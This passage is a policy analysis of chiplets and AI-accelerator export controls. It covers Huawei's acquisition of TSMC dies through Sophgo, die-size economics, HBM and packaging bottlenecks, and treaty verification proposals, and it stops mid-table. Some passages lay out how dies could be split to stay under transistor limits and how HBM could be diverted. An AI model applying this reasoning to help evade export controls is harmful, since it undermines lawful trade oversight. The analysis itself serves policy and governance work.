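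At 5 picojoules per bit, CloudMatrix's network would take 16 watts per accelerator to carry 0.4 terabytes per second. That is less than a 10-terabyte-per-second link inside a package would take, because the network carries so much less data, even though it uses more energy per bit. More power goes to the extra accelerators, switches and optical parts, and to processors waiting for data. Patel and colleagues judge Huawei's hardware to be less efficient than its Western competitors. Some of that gap comes from SMIC's older manufacturing process, which would remain a disadvantage even if Huawei used Nvidia's network.

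Better optical links could make networks a closer substitute for large packages. In simulations by Bai and colleagues, clusters with chiplets and ordinary InfiniBand networks did only modestly better than H100 clusters. With optical links, small packages matched the throughput of large ones, but the clusters cost more because they needed more optical switches. Huawei is moving toward such links. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that its planned Ascend 960 system places optical components close to the accelerator packages.

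### The size at which division stops being cheap

Graening, Pal and Gupta explain in *Chiplets* that higher yield and design reuse favour small dies, while links and assembly favour large ones. Estimates of the best size differ because researchers include different costs. Peng and colleagues estimate 40 to 160 square millimetres, depending on the language model, for a design without advanced packaging. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of chiplets for vehicles, cites 40 to 80 square millimetres for processor logic at 7 nm and about 200 for less regular circuits.

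For an accelerator with fast links and HBM, the lower end of these ranges is probably too small. Feng and Ma find that dividing an 800 square millimetre chip at 5 nm into five dies of about 160 square millimetres, rather than three of about 270, reduces the cost of defects by less than 10% while adding overhead. Dividing a chip into dies as small as about 200 square millimetres therefore costs little and often saves money. Between 200 and about 80, die size makes little difference to the total cost. Below 80, the extra link area and power become a drawback, and below about 50, assembly losses also become serious unless bonding is nearly perfect. With a poor process, all these sizes are smaller because division improves yield more.

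A limit of 30 billion transistors per die would allow die sizes well within the cheap or neutral range. Even at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, Epoch AI's figure for the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, a die could cover 134 square millimetres. A TPP limit of 1,600 per die is stricter. It would require dies of about 80 square millimetres for an H100, at the edge of the cheap range, and about 45 for a B300. If BIS left the TPP limit unchanged, each faster generation would need smaller dies to stay below it, and dividing them would cost more.

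## Has anyone got dies past a foundry and assembled the accelerator afterwards?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, obtained dies from TSMC through another company, at least two million by most estimates, and built them into its own accelerators. But the dies were large, at about 665 square millimetres, and false information about the customer and the purpose was enough to get TSMC to make them. There is no public case of a buyer making dies small to pass a foundry's screen.

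### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's first large accelerator, the Ascend 910, from 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes the 910's package as containing one computing die, one input-output die, four stacks of HBM and two dummy dies with no circuits. US restrictions ended that business in September 2020. Huawei then redesigned the computing die so that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make it, and called the new accelerator the Ascend 910B.

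SMIC struggled to produce enough dies for Huawei. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to BIS, Huawei got millions more from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 by using the chip designer Sophgo as a front. Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if they were for its own products. TSMC shipped the dies unpackaged, and Huawei's side of the supply chain added the memory and assembled the accelerators.

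Sophgo had a real business, though some accounts call it a shell company. Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, describes it as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain, which makes chips for mining Bitcoin. Sophgo had more than ten research sites in China and operations in Singapore and the United States. An order from Sophgo for AI dies would not have looked strange in itself.

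In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo the same month. In November, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025), the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, and BIS published the foundry rule.

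In a statement on its website, Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. The match between the dies doesn't show how they got to Huawei, and a third company could have passed them on. But the die worked in Huawei's own accelerator, and a designer with no link to Huawei would have had little reason to order such a die. Huawei did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2025).

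TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. In its annual report, TSMC added that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products. The Taipei Times (2025) noted that this statement came months after the Huawei discovery.

TSMC's point about the end user is fair, but the company had the die's layout. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. On this view, TSMC could have refused the order without knowing anything about Huawei.

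### One die in two accelerators

Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, contains two computing dies instead of one. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC silicon and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in the package.

TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had "analyzed [...] in October 2024", not a newer or more advanced one, and that it had since halted production and sales. TSMC was defending itself against the suspicion that it was still supplying Huawei, but its reply also confirmed that both accelerators used the same die design. TSMC's wafers were therefore the same for the 910B, which has one such die, and the 910C, which has two.

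Before this teardown, sources disagreed about what the 910C contained. The teardown contradicts Tom's Hardware, which argued in early 2025 that the chip had a single computing die, made by SMIC, and had nothing to do with TSMC. SMIC may still have made the dies in other 910Cs, since Patel and colleagues count dies from both foundries in Huawei's production.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

The lower of the two main estimates comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the report says government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS adds "if true" because it could not count the dies itself.

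Patel and colleagues, who track chip supply chains for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number at more than 2.9 million. Heim also estimated nearly three million, counting chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei". Both estimates are consistent with "more than 2 million", which is a minimum.

The number of accelerators depends on which model Huawei built. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so the last row of the table subtracts a quarter.

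| | From 2 million dies | From 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, one die each | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Ascend 910C, two dies each | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| Ascend 910C, after packaging losses | 750,000 | about 1.09 million |

The value of the wafers offers a rough check on both estimates. A post on SemiWiki quotes CSIS's estimate that about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer. Peng and colleagues assume that a 7 nm wafer costs $10,000, so $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. TSMC would have needed a yield of 50% to get 2 million usable dies from them, or about 73% to get 2.9 million. Under the simple yield model, 51% of dies would have no defects at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Huawei could also use many defective dies, because it ships most Ascends with some computing circuits switched off. Both estimates are therefore plausible,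 but the check isn't fully independent because the committee took the $500 million figure from SemiAnalysis.

Either number of dies made a large difference to Huawei. CSIS's source said only about 16 of the 80 dies on a SMIC wafer were fully functional. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), summarising the same CSIS report, gives SMIC's 7 nm capacity as 20,000 wafers a month. At those rates, SMIC would have needed its entire 7 nm capacity for about six months to make 2 million fully functional dies, or nine months to make 2.9 million.

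Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would make 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those accelerators contain roughly 2 million dies, so 2.9 million dies from TSMC could have supplied almost all of them, even after packaging losses. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will have used it up by the end of 2026.

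Notebookcheck puts the 910C's performance at about half that of an Nvidia H100. By that measure, the 910Cs in the last row of the table would equal between 375,000 and 545,000 H100s. According to CSIS, xAI's Colossus, the largest AI computing cluster in the world in early 2025, had 200,000 H100s. These comparisons are theoretical and assume that Huawei had enough memory to finish every accelerator.

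### Did the United States fine TSMC?

No fine has been made public. The $1 billion figure comes from the April 2025 Reuters report, in which two unnamed people said TSMC could face a penalty of that size or more. They said US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion maximum would be consistent with wafers worth about $500 million. The Commerce Department had taken no public action by then. It usually begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and allows 30 days to respond.

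In August 2026, a letter from the House Select Committee on China still described the penalty as "potential", although Notebookcheck had written in October 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". The House Select Committee on China (2025) could also give the impression that the matter was closed, because that December it praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable".

When BIS settles a case like this, the company and the amount usually become public. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports a settlement over sensors and software that Bosch shipped between 2020 and 2024. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. A $1 billion fine for TSMC would be more than three times as large as Seagate's.

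### Which test would have caught the dies?

Each of these dies measured about 665 square millimetres, more than three quarters of the reticle limit, and nobody had to disguise that size. Analysts usually put the maximum density of TSMC's first 7 nm process at about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives a nominal count of about 61 billion per die. At the lower density of a real product, such as the 65 million per square millimetre of Nvidia's Ampere generation, the count would be about 43 billion.

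The dies were also over the performance thresholds. The 910C's peak speed is usually given as about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which corresponds to a TPP of about 12,500 for the package and 6,200 for each die. A single die would fall under 3A090.a at any performance density, so an honest customer in China would have needed a licence for it even though TSMC was shipping only part of an accelerator.

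The table compares the tests that BIS has used, and adds two simple die-level limits that it has not.

| Test | Would it have stopped the order? |
|---|---|
| Performance thresholds of 2023 | Only if TSMC knew the die's true performance |
| Red Flag 19 of 2023: over 50 billion transistors, with HBM | Uncertain |
| Foundry rule of 2025: presumption, with a limit of 30 billion transistors per package | Yes |
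| Die-level limit of 50 billion transistors | Yes by the nominal count, perhaps not by the true count |
| Die-level limit of 30 billion transistors | Yes by either count |

The performance thresholds failed because they depended on the customer's honesty. The House committee wrote that before 2025, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and end user. What Sophgo told TSMC about this die's performance isn't public.

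Red Flag 19 depended less on what the customer said about performance, but it would have been easy to miss. It came out in October 2023, too late to catch earlier orders. TSMC might have put the die on either side of 50 billion transistors, depending on how it counted. TSMC also did not add the HBM, so it would have had to learn from the customer, or work out from the layout, that the finished product would contain any.

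The 2025 rule avoids both problems. It would have made TSMC presume that the die was controlled, with or without HBM. Sophgo could not have vouched for the die, because the company was headquartered in China and BIS had not approved it. No packaging house could truthfully have attested that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, because one die alone had well over that number. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence, however many dies went into each package.

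A plain die-level limit of 30 billion transistors would have worked just as well. The Huawei case is therefore good evidence for measuring dies at the foundry instead of trusting the customer's description. It doesn't show that chiplets can defeat a die-level threshold, because no foundry applied such a threshold and the dies would have exceeded it.

Today, the same buyer would need a different cover story or redesigned dies. It could order through a chip designer approved under US rules. CSIS warned that companies on the approved lists might be tempted by profit to place orders for Huawei, and that Huawei could try the same approach with Samsung or Intel. Patel and colleagues think Huawei has already used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a data-centre processor called KunPeng 930. They believe the processor was made at 5 nm, a more advanced node than the one used for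 the Ascend dies. Neither product is an accelerator, and the claim is SemiAnalysis's own inference, so it is weaker evidence than the Ascend teardowns.

The other option is to divide the die. Half of it would still have slightly more than 30 billion transistors by the nominal count, so the buyer would need three parts of about 222 square millimetres, with 20 billion transistors each. A 910C would then have six computing dies instead of two. This would get around a die-level limit, but under the foundry rule the package would still count as having about 121 billion transistors.

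BIS tightened the rule again in November 2026, and TSMC has responded. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence.

### Biren's open redesign

The Chinese company Biren also ran into US limits with a multi-die accelerator, but it did not hide what the product was for. Biren presented the BR100 in August 2022, two months before the first US chip controls. TSMC made it at 7 nm. The BR100 has two identical computing dies of about 537 square millimetres each and 77 billion transistors in total. Biren advertised about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 16,000, slightly more than an H100's.

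Before the October 2022 rule came out, Biren's website listed the BR100's data rate to other chips as 640 gigabytes per second. Afterwards it listed 576, just under the rule's bandwidth condition of 600. The BR100's computing power was still more than three times the TPP limit, but the rule no longer covered the chip.

Like Nvidia's A800 and H800, the redesigned BR100 relied on a weakness in the written rule, and anyone who compared the old and new specifications could see how. BIS could therefore respond by changing the rule, as it did in October 2023, when it also put Biren on the restricted trade list. A new formula would not have helped against Sophgo, because the problem there was false information.

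Biren's use of two dies in the BR100 was an ordinary design choice, unrelated to the later redesign, which openly changed one specification. Each die would have about 38 billion transistors, which is under a die-level limit of 50 billion but over one of 30 billion. Neither limit existed when Biren designed the dies, and dividing the chip did not bring it under the 2022 thresholds.

### Why nobody has found small dies made to pass a screen

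The idea of making dies small to get them past a foundry has so far appeared only in warnings. When BIS warned of it in January 2025, it did not name a company that had done it. The closest thing to a public allegation is the Korean trade press's account of why BIS amended the foundry rule in November 2026, which explains the rule's purpose but does not document a diverted die.

Easier alternatives explain the lack of cases up to 2024. Huawei had a strong motive and a great deal of money, but it could get full-size dies by lying about them, so dividing them would have meant a new design for no benefit. Buyers could also avoid foundries altogether by getting finished accelerators on the black market. CSIS cites interviews by *The Information* in mid-2024 with people from eight networks that smuggled finished Nvidia H100s into China. Each network provided evidence of transactions worth more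 than $100 million.

The incentive to use small dies has changed since January 2025, because a foundry now has to treat a large die from an unknown customer as controlled. The lack of known cases since then is weaker evidence, partly because these schemes take time to discover. Sophgo's orders began in 2023, and TechInsights found the die in October 2024. The public learned what was in the 910C a year later. If a buyer ordered small dies in 2025, packaged them in 2026 and is only now installing the accelerators, there might be no sign of it yet.

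Discovery also depended on an outside laboratory obtaining the product. Huawei announces its accelerators and sells them to customers, so TechInsights could get one. A buyer who kept every accelerator in its own data centres would leave investigators with much less evidence. Governments may also know of cases they have not published. In August 2026 the House committee asked BIS whether it had found any diversion that resulted from foundries not following the rule, but the committee requested the answer in a staff briefing, which need not become public.

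Small dies would help the buyer when the foundry decides whether to accept the order, but they would not make a scheme harder to detect once a laboratory had the package. TechInsights could open a package with six dies as easily as one with two, and TSMC could compare each die with its customers' designs, as it did with Sophgo's.

The absence of cases also doesn't mean the method is impractical. Dies of about 222 square millimetres, the size that would bring each die in Huawei's design under 30 billion transistors, are in the range where dividing a chip costs little and often saves money. Huawei's Ascend 950 already uses smaller dies than the 910C, and Huawei's suppliers have joined two computing dies in one package for the 910C. But they were losing about a quarter of those packages in early 2025, and would probably lose more with six dies in each.

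## What is still needed to turn the dies into an accelerator?

A buyer who has obtained small dies from a foundry still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an interposer and a substrate to mount the dies on, a packaging line, and machines to test the finished package. In China in 2026, HBM is the hardest of these to get, because three foreign companies make nearly all of it and US rules restrict its sale. Chinese packaging companies can already assemble accelerators if they can get the dies and memory.

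| Input | Main suppliers | How concentrated | US control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and its partners, Intel, several Chinese firms | TSMC far ahead | Limits who can vouch for dies from foreign foundries |
| Interposers | Foundries with older processes | Low | None on passive interposers |
| Substrates | Specialists in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Moderate, but one firm dominates a key material | No performance threshold |
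| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Very high | Licence needed for China, usually refused to Chinese companies |
| Testers | Advantest, Teradyne | High | Mainly on sales to listed companies |

### How much packaging capacity there is

TSMC measures its CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers, each enough for perhaps 20 large accelerators. TrendForce (2026) reports an estimate for 2026 of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at other packaging houses. It also reports that TSMC expects its capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027.

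Demand for advanced packaging has grown as fast as capacity. TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Capacity was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). New lines take time to add because packaging equipment arrives at least seven to nine months after it is ordered (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). A buyer trying to conceal the finished accelerator would avoid TSMC anyway, since TSMC would see the whole package.

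The main packaging houses in mainland China are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. China had 38% of the world market for assembly, testing and packaging in early 2024, according to Semafor's *China invests in ‘Chiplet Valley’ to bypass US sanctions*, but that figure includes simple packaging for cheap chips, so Huawei's output is a better guide to how much advanced packaging its suppliers need. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and assumes that 80% of 910C packages survive assembly. If every accelerator needed a 2,500-square-millimetre interposer and 20 fitted on a wafer, Huawei's suppliers would use about 7,800 wafers a month, or roughly 6% of TSMC's capacity. This is probably an overestimate, because many of Huawei's 2026 accelerators are smaller. The worldwide shortage of packaging therefore doesn't prevent China from packaging enough for Huawei, let alone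 for a buyer with a few thousand accelerators.

Chinese packaging is less reliable than TSMC's. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98% (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*), while Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's suppliers lose one in five 910C packages.

The tools for joining dies are fairly easy for Chinese firms to buy. Epoch AI lists machines for bonding wafers or dies, cutting dies apart, and inspecting bonds as uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding dies copper to copper, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own machine in March 2026. Controls are tighter on the tools that make the vertical wires through silicon, which HBM needs most.

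### Interposers, substrates and testers

A foundry can make a passive interposer on an old process such as 65 nm, which Chinese foundries have had for years. The US performance thresholds don't apply to the interposer because it does no computing.

The substrate is the base that connects the package to the circuit board. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the largest suppliers. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the most advanced substrates. A control on the film would need to cover little more than one company, but the film also goes into ordinary laptop and server processors, so a seller would learn little from an order about whether it was for accelerators.

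Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the machines that test large chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US licence requirements to foreign-made test equipment for certain listed companies that the bureau links to advanced chipmaking in China. But the rule generally exempts exports from Japan and certain other countries. An unlisted packaging company can buy testers even more freely.

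### Tongfu's licence from AMD

Tongfu, one of China's largest packaging companies, has a permanent right to use American packaging technology. In *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Wilcox (2026) traces this right to a 2016 sale. AMD sold Tongfu affiliates 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. A Chinese state fund supplied roughly three quarters of the money.

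AMD also gave the plants a free and irrevocable licence to its packaging technology. Tongfu told the Chinese securities regulator that the plants would use it to serve "AMD and other customers", and that the licence would continue even if AMD sold its remaining 15% stake. The licence covers only those two sites but does not limit whose chips they package.

The list of approved packaging houses limits whose transistor counts a foreign foundry may accept. It doesn't affect this licence or what Chinese packaging houses can build. No mainland Chinese company is on the list, and the Penang plant can't join because its ultimate parent is Chinese, so a foundry under US rules can't rely on Tongfu's count of the transistors in a package. But Tongfu can still use AMD's methods to package dies from SMIC, which don't depend on the list. AMD can also keep sending Tongfu its ordinary processors, because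 AMD is an approved designer and can vouch for them itself.

It is less clear how much the licence helps with accelerators. The licence covers the basic packaging processes of 2016, while TSMC does the advanced packaging for AMD's MI300X. Wilcox argues that a company has to master the basic processes before it can do the advanced ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Tongfu has progressed to advanced packaging with AMD's help. Tongfu's filing names Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, as an important customer. Wilcox found no public filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for another customer, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend chips.

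The US government would also find it hard to cut Tongfu off without hurting AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025. Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take over that volume.

### How the control on memory works

BIS has controlled HBM on its own, separately from accelerators, since December 2024. The measure is:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area

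Exporting HBM to China requires a licence if the memory's bandwidth per unit area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS said all HBM stacks then in production exceeded this limit. The table gives approximate values for typical products.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X, used in phones and laptops | 68 | 174 | 0.4 | No |
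| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes, with an exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Yes |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Yes |

BIS chose bandwidth density instead of total bandwidth so that a designer couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller HBM chips. Half a stack has half the bandwidth and half the area, so its density is the same. Unlike the density test for processors, the memory control has no minimum that exempts small parts. It also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid it with a custom design of the same density.

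BIS is likely to refuse licences to companies headquartered in China but approve them for foreign companies with operations there. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they use US equipment to make their memory.

The control does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that the thresholds for processors are enough for such packages. But a weak processor may need no licence, so a seller can legally send HBM to China attached to one. The buyer could then try to remove the stacks and mount them beside its own dies. Some stacks would probably be ruined in the process, and a seller who knew of the plan could be liable.

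Another, narrower opening is deliberate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and partner countries send memory with a density below 3.3 to packaging sites in China without a licence. (CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold of the control itself, but the rule sets it at 2.) In practice, the exception covers HBM2, which was first sold in 2016. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, no distributor may handle it, and the finished package must stay below the processor thresholds.

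Many packaging sites, including Chinese ones, must also return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the memory units in them. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number sent, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to the companies involved. Someone diverting HBM this way would have to keep losses to 1% or less, or explain them.

### How short of memory China is

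Chinese companies bought heavily before the control took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks by then, and expects the supply to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year depends on four sources of memory:

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
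| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, because it infers them from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. The first row is better supported and matters more for a buyer of diverted dies. Half of Huawei's accelerators this year apparently have no HBM. The 950PR and 950DT use the same computing die, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory. A buyer without HBM could therefore still build a useful accelerator, but it would be slow at tasks that depend on memory.

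The shortage has raised prices. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that advanced memory can cost several times more through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other Chinese companies have raised accelerator prices by 20% to 50%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earned nearly all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with SK Hynix earning 50% of the total.

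CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to fill the gap with HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory that the foreign firms already sell in volume. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making it in small quantities. In late October, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that customers had received samples and that limited production would begin within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT's willingness to start production at such a low yield probably means that its customers will pay very high prices.

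CXMT's HBM production will probably improve. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which the company's HBM wafer output rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. On that forecast, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

### Why Chinese companies back chiplets anyway

Chinese companies have reasons to divide and stack dies even when no foreign foundry is involved. SMIC makes Huawei's dies in China, so Huawei doesn't have to keep them under a US threshold to get them made. But SMIC can't offer nodes as advanced as TSMC's newest. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes chiplets as a way to design around the controls by joining less advanced dies to match a leading-edge chip.

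Huawei wants the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's process to become only 20% denser in that time. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Stacking could go further. Huawei's version, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two dies and bonds them face to face. It makes sense to start with small dies because more of the stacks would work. Epoch AI calculates that, at a defect density that gives a 137 square millimetre phone die a yield of 70%, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from 800 square millimetre dies, not counting bonding failures. Testing dies before bonding would reduce the loss, but small dies would still have an advantage.

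Stacking memory directly on logic could also reduce the need for HBM. Data then crosses the whole face of the die instead of its edge, and the memory can be ordinary DRAM. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier.

Copper-to-copper bonding already works in some products. The memory maker YMTC uses it to join dies in its flash memory, and the Jasminer X4, a Chinese chip for mining cryptocurrency, uses it to join memory to logic. Neither is close to an AI accelerator in heat or complexity. According to Huawei's own figures, folding made its 2026 phone processor 54% denser and cut its power use by 41%, but the company doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

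The start-up Dongfang Suanxin is at an earlier stage. Cao (2026) reports in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* that it was founded in 2024 and first spoke publicly in July 2026. Its head, Wei Shaojun, is also vice-president of China's semiconductor industry association. The company says it stacks memory close to the computing circuits and relies entirely on Chinese suppliers. Without measured speed, yield or output, it is hard to judge from these announcements whether stacking can replace HBM.

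Public money has helped. Semafor reported in 2024 that a state research fund would give up to $6.5 million to academic chiplet projects over four years, and that the city of Wuxi was trying to attract companies to a "Chiplet Valley". The research grants are far smaller than the state fund's share of the Tongfu purchase, which was for working factories.

### Are packaging and memory still bottlenecks?

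High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit, at least for mass production. Epoch AI considers it the main limit on Huawei and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, Epoch AI finds that it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 that instead named packaging as the limit on AI chips. The price rises and CXMT's decision to accept such poor yields fit Epoch AI's view better.

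The case that the controls are eroding is stronger for packaging than for memory. Chinese firms already package accelerators, can buy most of the bonding tools they need, and keep whatever technology they acquired before 2025. For memory, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* argues that the controls are having an effect but that Chinese companies still obtain HBM through loopholes and buy tools to make their own. Closing the loopholes would help most in the next two years or so, before CXMT's planned expansion makes imports less important.

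A national industry needs far more memory than a single buyer with diverted dies does. For 10,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, as much as an H100 has, the buyer would need 50,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes, or 0.4% of what Chinese companies stockpiled before the control. The memory would cost $1,200 per accelerator at Epoch AI's deliberately low price of $15 per gigabyte, and $6,000 at five times that price, still far less than the $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. A million accelerators would need 5 million stacks, and no known unofficial source could supply that many today.

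## Could an agreement count packages, wafers or memory instead of dies?

Officials applying an export rule decide whether one shipment needs a licence. An agreement that capped the number of accelerators would also require them to know how many exist, how many each country made this year, and where they went. Chiplets complicate the counting because 1,000 accelerators may contain 1,000 logic dies or 12,000. Counting any other unit would also leave gaps. The most reliable method would combine the foundries' figures for wafers and dies with the packaging houses' figures for packages, so that inspectors could check one set against the other.

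### What existing proposals would track

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and six would track chip production. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and two include a cap on production.

The alternative to tracking chips is to search for hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking to be more reliable because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

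*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how tracking could work. Monitors at the foundry would count the production line's output. The wafers would then go to other companies for cutting and packaging, with secure transport at each step. If wafers or dies went missing, the last company to hold them would be responsible. When the finished chip reached its owner, its ID number would be added to a directory, which would be updated whenever the chip was resold or damaged.

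Other proposals add details to this scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have foundries and chipmakers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would keep each chip in the registry until it is destroyed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting factories to check that they stay below a maximum number of chips or make only authorised designs.

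The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, monitoring would start at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. It would also cover factories that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A plant that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and a council led by the United States and China could cap annual production.

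The draft's definitions and its article on production do not mention chiplets, and neither does Shavit's account of the supply chain. None of the policies that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is specific to chiplets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists what an international body should register and inspect: AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment. The list omits packaging plants, where separate dies are combined into an accelerator.

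The draft treaty defines an AI chip as an integrated circuit designed mainly for AI computations, which could mean a bare die or a finished package. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips and wait for approval. If a bare computing die counts as a chip, this requirement applies to every delivery from a foundry to a packaging plant. If it doesn't, the foundry could send dies to any packaging plant without notice, and inspectors would have to detect a missing delivery by other means.

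### How many dies fit on a wafer

Engineers estimate the number of complete dies on a wafer with this formula:

Dies per wafer = π × d² / (4 × S) − π × d / √(2 × S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and Huawei's 665 square millimetre Ascend die, the result is 80 dies, the same as CSIS's estimate.

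The table compares an H100-size die with seven chiplets of about the same total area. The yields come from the simple model, assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| | One die of 814 mm² | Seven dies of 115 mm² |
|---|---|---|
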